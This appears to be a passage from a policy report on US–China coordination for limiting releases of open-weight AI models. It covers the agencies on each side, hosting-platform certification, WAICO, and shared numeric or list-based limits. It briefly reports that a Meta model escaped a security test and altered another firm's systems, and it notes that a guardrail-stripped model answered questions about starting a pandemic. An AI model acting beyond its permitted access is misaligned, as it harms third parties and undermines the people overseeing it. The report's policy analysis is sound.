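| Country | Body | What it holds, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| US | CAISI | Most of the government's experience in testing frontier models, but no power to stop a release |
| US | NSA | Expertise in hacking and the final say on which models the June order covers, but an intelligence agency is awkward in talks with China |
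| US | Office of the National Cyber Director, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA | Coordination of network defence, but little remit beyond it |
| US | Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, but a narrow field |
| US | Commerce Department's export control bureau | Power to require export licences, which it used against Anthropic in June |
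| US | Treasury | Leadership of the talks and access to Trump, but a small staff and no traditional role in AI |
| US | State Department | Arms control and diplomacy, but no control over releases |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Clearance of public chatbots, with a focus on online content and data |
| China | Ministries for industry and for science | Technical standards, industrial policy and research funding |
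| China | National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and data-centre policy, but it is not mainly a technical agency |
| China | Ministries of public security and state security | Policing, intelligence and cyber expertise, mostly out of foreigners' sight |
| China | MOFCOM | Export controls and a seat in the talks, but higher-ranking bodies can step in |
| China | Foreign Ministry | China's voice abroad, but no power to direct the domestic agencies |
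| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of research institutes, some of which test models, with no official authority |

CAISI is the obvious tester on the American side. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it evaluate their models, but only by voluntary agreement. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new leader, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while agencies carried out the new executive order. That pause was either short or incomplete, since CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

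Authority also shifts within the US government. In mid-November the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. Its press release, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. From that rule, a Chinese official could not tell whether Commerce, the Treasury or the National Security Council decides American technology controls.

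China divides authority differently. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who meets Bessent, oversees finance and trade, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. The October draft would let MOFCOM license the export of weights but includes no test of how dangerous a model is. American officials might hesitate to work with some of the institutes that could run such a test. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist.

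Asia Society expects the two countries to need at least one to two years to build a working arrangement. They could move faster by connecting offices that already exist. CAISI and the export control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, so CAISI could test a model and the bureau could act on the result. MOFCOM could ask for a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory before it grants an automatic licence. The American part would be harder, because officials would need firmer legal authority over publication than they had over Fable 5 and would have to deal with the free speech objections.

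### American policy on open weights since 2024

The United States lacks an agency for open releases partly by choice. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares this option, which includes building the capacity to respond, with restricting the weights of powerful models and with simply accepting or promoting openness. In its summary, NTIA (2024) stressed that open weights make AI tools available to small companies, researchers, non-profits and individuals.

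According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials were to measure how long open models took to match closed ones, develop benchmarks and definitions for possible action, and keep enough experts in government to judge the evidence. They could then restrict access to open models if the evidence justified it. More than two years later, CAISI regularly measures the lag, but the government has not publicly defined when it would act on an open model.

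The main weakness of waiting, which NTIA recognised, is that evidence of a serious risk might appear only after someone has released a model capable of causing it. Closed models give officials some warning, but only while they are ahead of open-weight ones.

The Biden and Trump administrations have both mostly followed NTIA's advice. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that placed export controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

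The dispute over Kimi K3 looked likely to change this. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Lawfare reported that officials were also considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. But by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation. It adopted narrower restrictions, such as the November order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

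*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration had exempted American open-weight models from its new voluntary review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and smaller technology companies, and uses Meta's models to show why it is odd. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Because Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, the exemption would spare that version a government review, even though publishing the weights makes any mistake permanent.

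### Certification by hosting platforms

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, has also suggested using the platforms to enforce a limit. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body first write standards for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would then test models against these standards and certify those that pass. GitHub, Hugging Face and cloud providers would have to make sure that any foreign open model had an American safety certificate before hosting it.

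Enforcing the limit through well-known model platforms and cloud services is attractive because American law can reach them even when it cannot reach the developer. Most businesses get their models this way, and few would look elsewhere for an uncertified one. The table shows how far this approach would extend.

| Route to an uncertified model | Would certification stop it? |
|---|---|
| Download from Hugging Face or GitHub | Yes |
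| Ready-made service from an American cloud provider | Yes |
| Rented American machines, loaded with the customer's own copy | Only if the provider inspects what customers run |
| Altered copy under another name | Only if the host recognises it |
| Mirror site or cloud provider in another country | No, unless that country has the same rule |
| Direct file sharing between users | No |

MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread around the world "in minutes". For the largest models it takes a little longer. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so on a connection of one gigabit per second a download would last

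$$\frac{1.4\times10^{12}\times 8}{10^{9}}\approx 11{,}200\ \text{seconds}$$

or about three hours. That is hardly an obstacle. In peer-to-peer sharing, people who have parts of a file pass them directly to one another, so there is no central site to shut down.

MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns even though some criminals still get them, and that a ban would make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary users. This is a fair point about casual offenders, but it is much weaker for a skilled group, which needs only one copy and can duplicate it for free. Such a group would still need powerful machines, and cloud providers could make those harder to rent by checking customers' identities. But a provider that rents out bare machines doesn't normally inspect the files customers load onto them.

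Hosts would also need a way to recognise altered copies of a restricted model. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, but slightly retraining the model or compressing its weights changes the hash. AI Security Ops, a security podcast, raises the question of whether such changes make bans on particular models impractical. Hugging Face has millions of models, so it would be more realistic to test only very large uploads and those whose owners say they derive from a restricted model than to test every upload, though a dishonest uploader could lie about a model's origin.

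The auditors would also have to test more than whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was any good, so the example is weak evidence of capability, but it does show why refusal rates would be a poor basis for a certificate.

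Suppose the rule had been in force when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and certification had taken until 8 December, the date of AISI's assessment. Hugging Face would have had to keep the model off its site for 34 days. Moonshot could have posted it on a Chinese platform on the first day, where an attacker in Ohio could have downloaded it. The delay would mainly have affected American companies that follow the rules, including defenders.

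If Chinese platforms had to wait for the same certificate, no major site could legally supply a first copy without it. Hosting rules would therefore achieve far more as part of an agreement than as an American measure. MacCarthy hopes that China might adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Relying on the American one seems unlikely, since Beijing would have to accept American certificates for Chinese models. A version that Beijing could accept would cover Amazon's Ergo on the same terms as Kimi and let each country's auditors see the other's results.

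Remler (2026) proposes two lighter options in *Red Lines*. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and it would set best practices for testing by cloud providers that run models from untrusted developers. The 72-hour target is ambitious, as the department had published only three such assessments by June, each weeks or months late. An assessment published after release could also only warn hosts and defenders, not keep the weights private. Another light option is for hosts to check the identity of everyone who downloads a powerful model, but Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks.

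### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

An international body would avoid having one country certify another's models. China has already founded one for AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

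China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories to the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China's state broadcaster reported that more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined at the end of July. Neither the United States nor any other major Western democracy has joined, and India's World does not expect any of them to.

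WAICO will have a council and a secretariat. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications agencies, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open source. The known functions do not include testing models for dangerous abilities or stopping a release, and WAICO's support for open source might make it reluctant to do either.

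It is also slow compared with the progress of open models, which caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at hacking in about five months. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, more than 15 months after Li's proposal, and China was the first country to do so. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that 38 countries were now founding members and that the organisation would concentrate on practical help for developing countries.

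Völkerrechtsblog, a site on international law, published a proposal for a stronger WAICO that would harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors track nuclear material, which is scarce and difficult to make. Model weights are easy to copy and hide, so inspectors could not track them in the same way. An international body would be more useful before a model is released, if both governments trusted its staff to observe the tests.

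Washington is unlikely to trust WAICO in that role. Xiao reports that some American policy circles see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places WAICO within an open contest between the two countries, partly over who sets the world's rules for AI. The White House has also rejected global governance of AI in general.

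The countries that did join have a serious concern, even if their organisation never regulates a model. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council that safety measures could become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes the remark as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open source. A release limit could also fit the description, because two countries would decide that nobody may download certain models while their own companies and security services kept using them.

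That objection is strongest against a permanent limit with secret criteria, and has less force against a delay that applies to a handful of models for publicly stated reasons. Pakistan also has something to gain, since an AI-assisted attack could hit a hospital in Karachi as easily as one in Shanghai. Washington and Beijing could offer other countries' defenders early access to a restricted model through its developer's service, and invite them to comment on the list of harms. Neither step would require giving WAICO or the UN a veto.

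### Three separate decisions

Each of the four possible deciders lacks something, but a limit can depend on more than one of them. Setting and enforcing it requires three tasks: deciding which harms are unacceptable, finding out what a model can do, and allowing or stopping the release. In the following example, a company wants to publish a model that is good at hacking.

| Decision | Example | Suitable body |
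|---|---|---|
| Political | No open model may let an unskilled person shut down a defended hospital network | The two governments, after hearing from other countries |
| Technical | With its refusals removed, the model succeeds in three of 20 runs | Testers in both countries |
| Executive | The company must keep the weights private for now | The developer or its own government |

Politicians, not testers, have the right to decide how many attacks a society should tolerate in exchange for free models, but they are badly placed to judge whether three successes in 20 attempts is a lot. If one office makes all these decisions, it can also adjust the test to get the result it wants, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

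A second set of testers would catch some dangerous models that the first missed. Suppose each team fails to recognise a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If the teams make their mistakes independently and a developer needs both to approve, a dangerous model gets through 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But the chance that at least one team wrongly flags a safe model rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

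This is probably a good trade for an irreversible decision, especially if a flag leads to a delay and more tests, not a permanent ban. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same benchmarks, because they will tend to miss the same models. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly, which would help the testers compare methods, but they should keep some of their tests separate.

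Each country will almost certainly keep the executive decision for itself, because neither would let a foreign official order one of its companies to withhold a model.

### A shared number or a shared list

The two governments could express their political decision as a numerical limit. For example, they could agree that no company may publish a model that completes a certain simulated attack in more than half its runs. Alternatively, they could agree only on a list of unacceptable harms and let each country write its own rule for preventing them.

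A number treats every company alike, which is what Beijing has asked for. Moonshot and Amazon would both know the limit before they began training, and anyone with the right machines could check a published model against it. It also prevents one country from quietly adopting a looser rule. With two separate limits, the higher one would decide what people in both countries can download:

$$L_{\text{effective}}=\max(L_{\text{US}},\,L_{\text{China}})$$

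If the United States withheld models that scored above 60 on some test and China withheld those above 75, a Chinese company could publish a model scoring 70 and Americans could download it. The stricter American rule would restrain only American developers.

A numerical limit would be only as reliable as the test used to measure it. CAISI published two different scores for GLM-5.2 on the same hacking benchmark, and an agreed test would also become easier as companies trained for it. The two countries would have to negotiate again each time they updated the test, and neither could use its secret tests.

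A list avoids most of this. The United States could keep its classified tests, China could use its licensing system, and either could change its methods without asking the other. They could probably agree on a list sooner, too. Xiao suggests starting with voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and with protected categories of critical infrastructure. Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss than hacking, because each government has named them in official documents and neither wants third parties to have such weapons.

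The list would have to be short, because neither government would withhold a model for the other's political reasons. Remler argues sensibly that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones, but the dangers in his report include censorship and economic dependence on China. He notes that China's own safety framework includes "challenges to existing social order".

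The larger problem with a list is that two governments can agree on the wording and apply it very differently. One could interpret "meaningful help with a biological weapon" to cover almost any model that teaches chemistry well, while the other could interpret it to cover almost nothing.

They could reduce this problem by using a numerical limit to delay a release instead of banning it. Any model that scored above an agreed level on a public test would have to be available only online for, say, 90 days before its developer published the weights. During that time each country would run its own tests, including secret ones, and judge the model against the shared list. American testers who found a serious danger in a Chinese model would tell MOFCOM, which would decide whether to license the release, and Chinese testers could give similar warnings about American models. The public test could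 then be fairly crude, since wrongly flagging a harmless model would only delay its release by three months.
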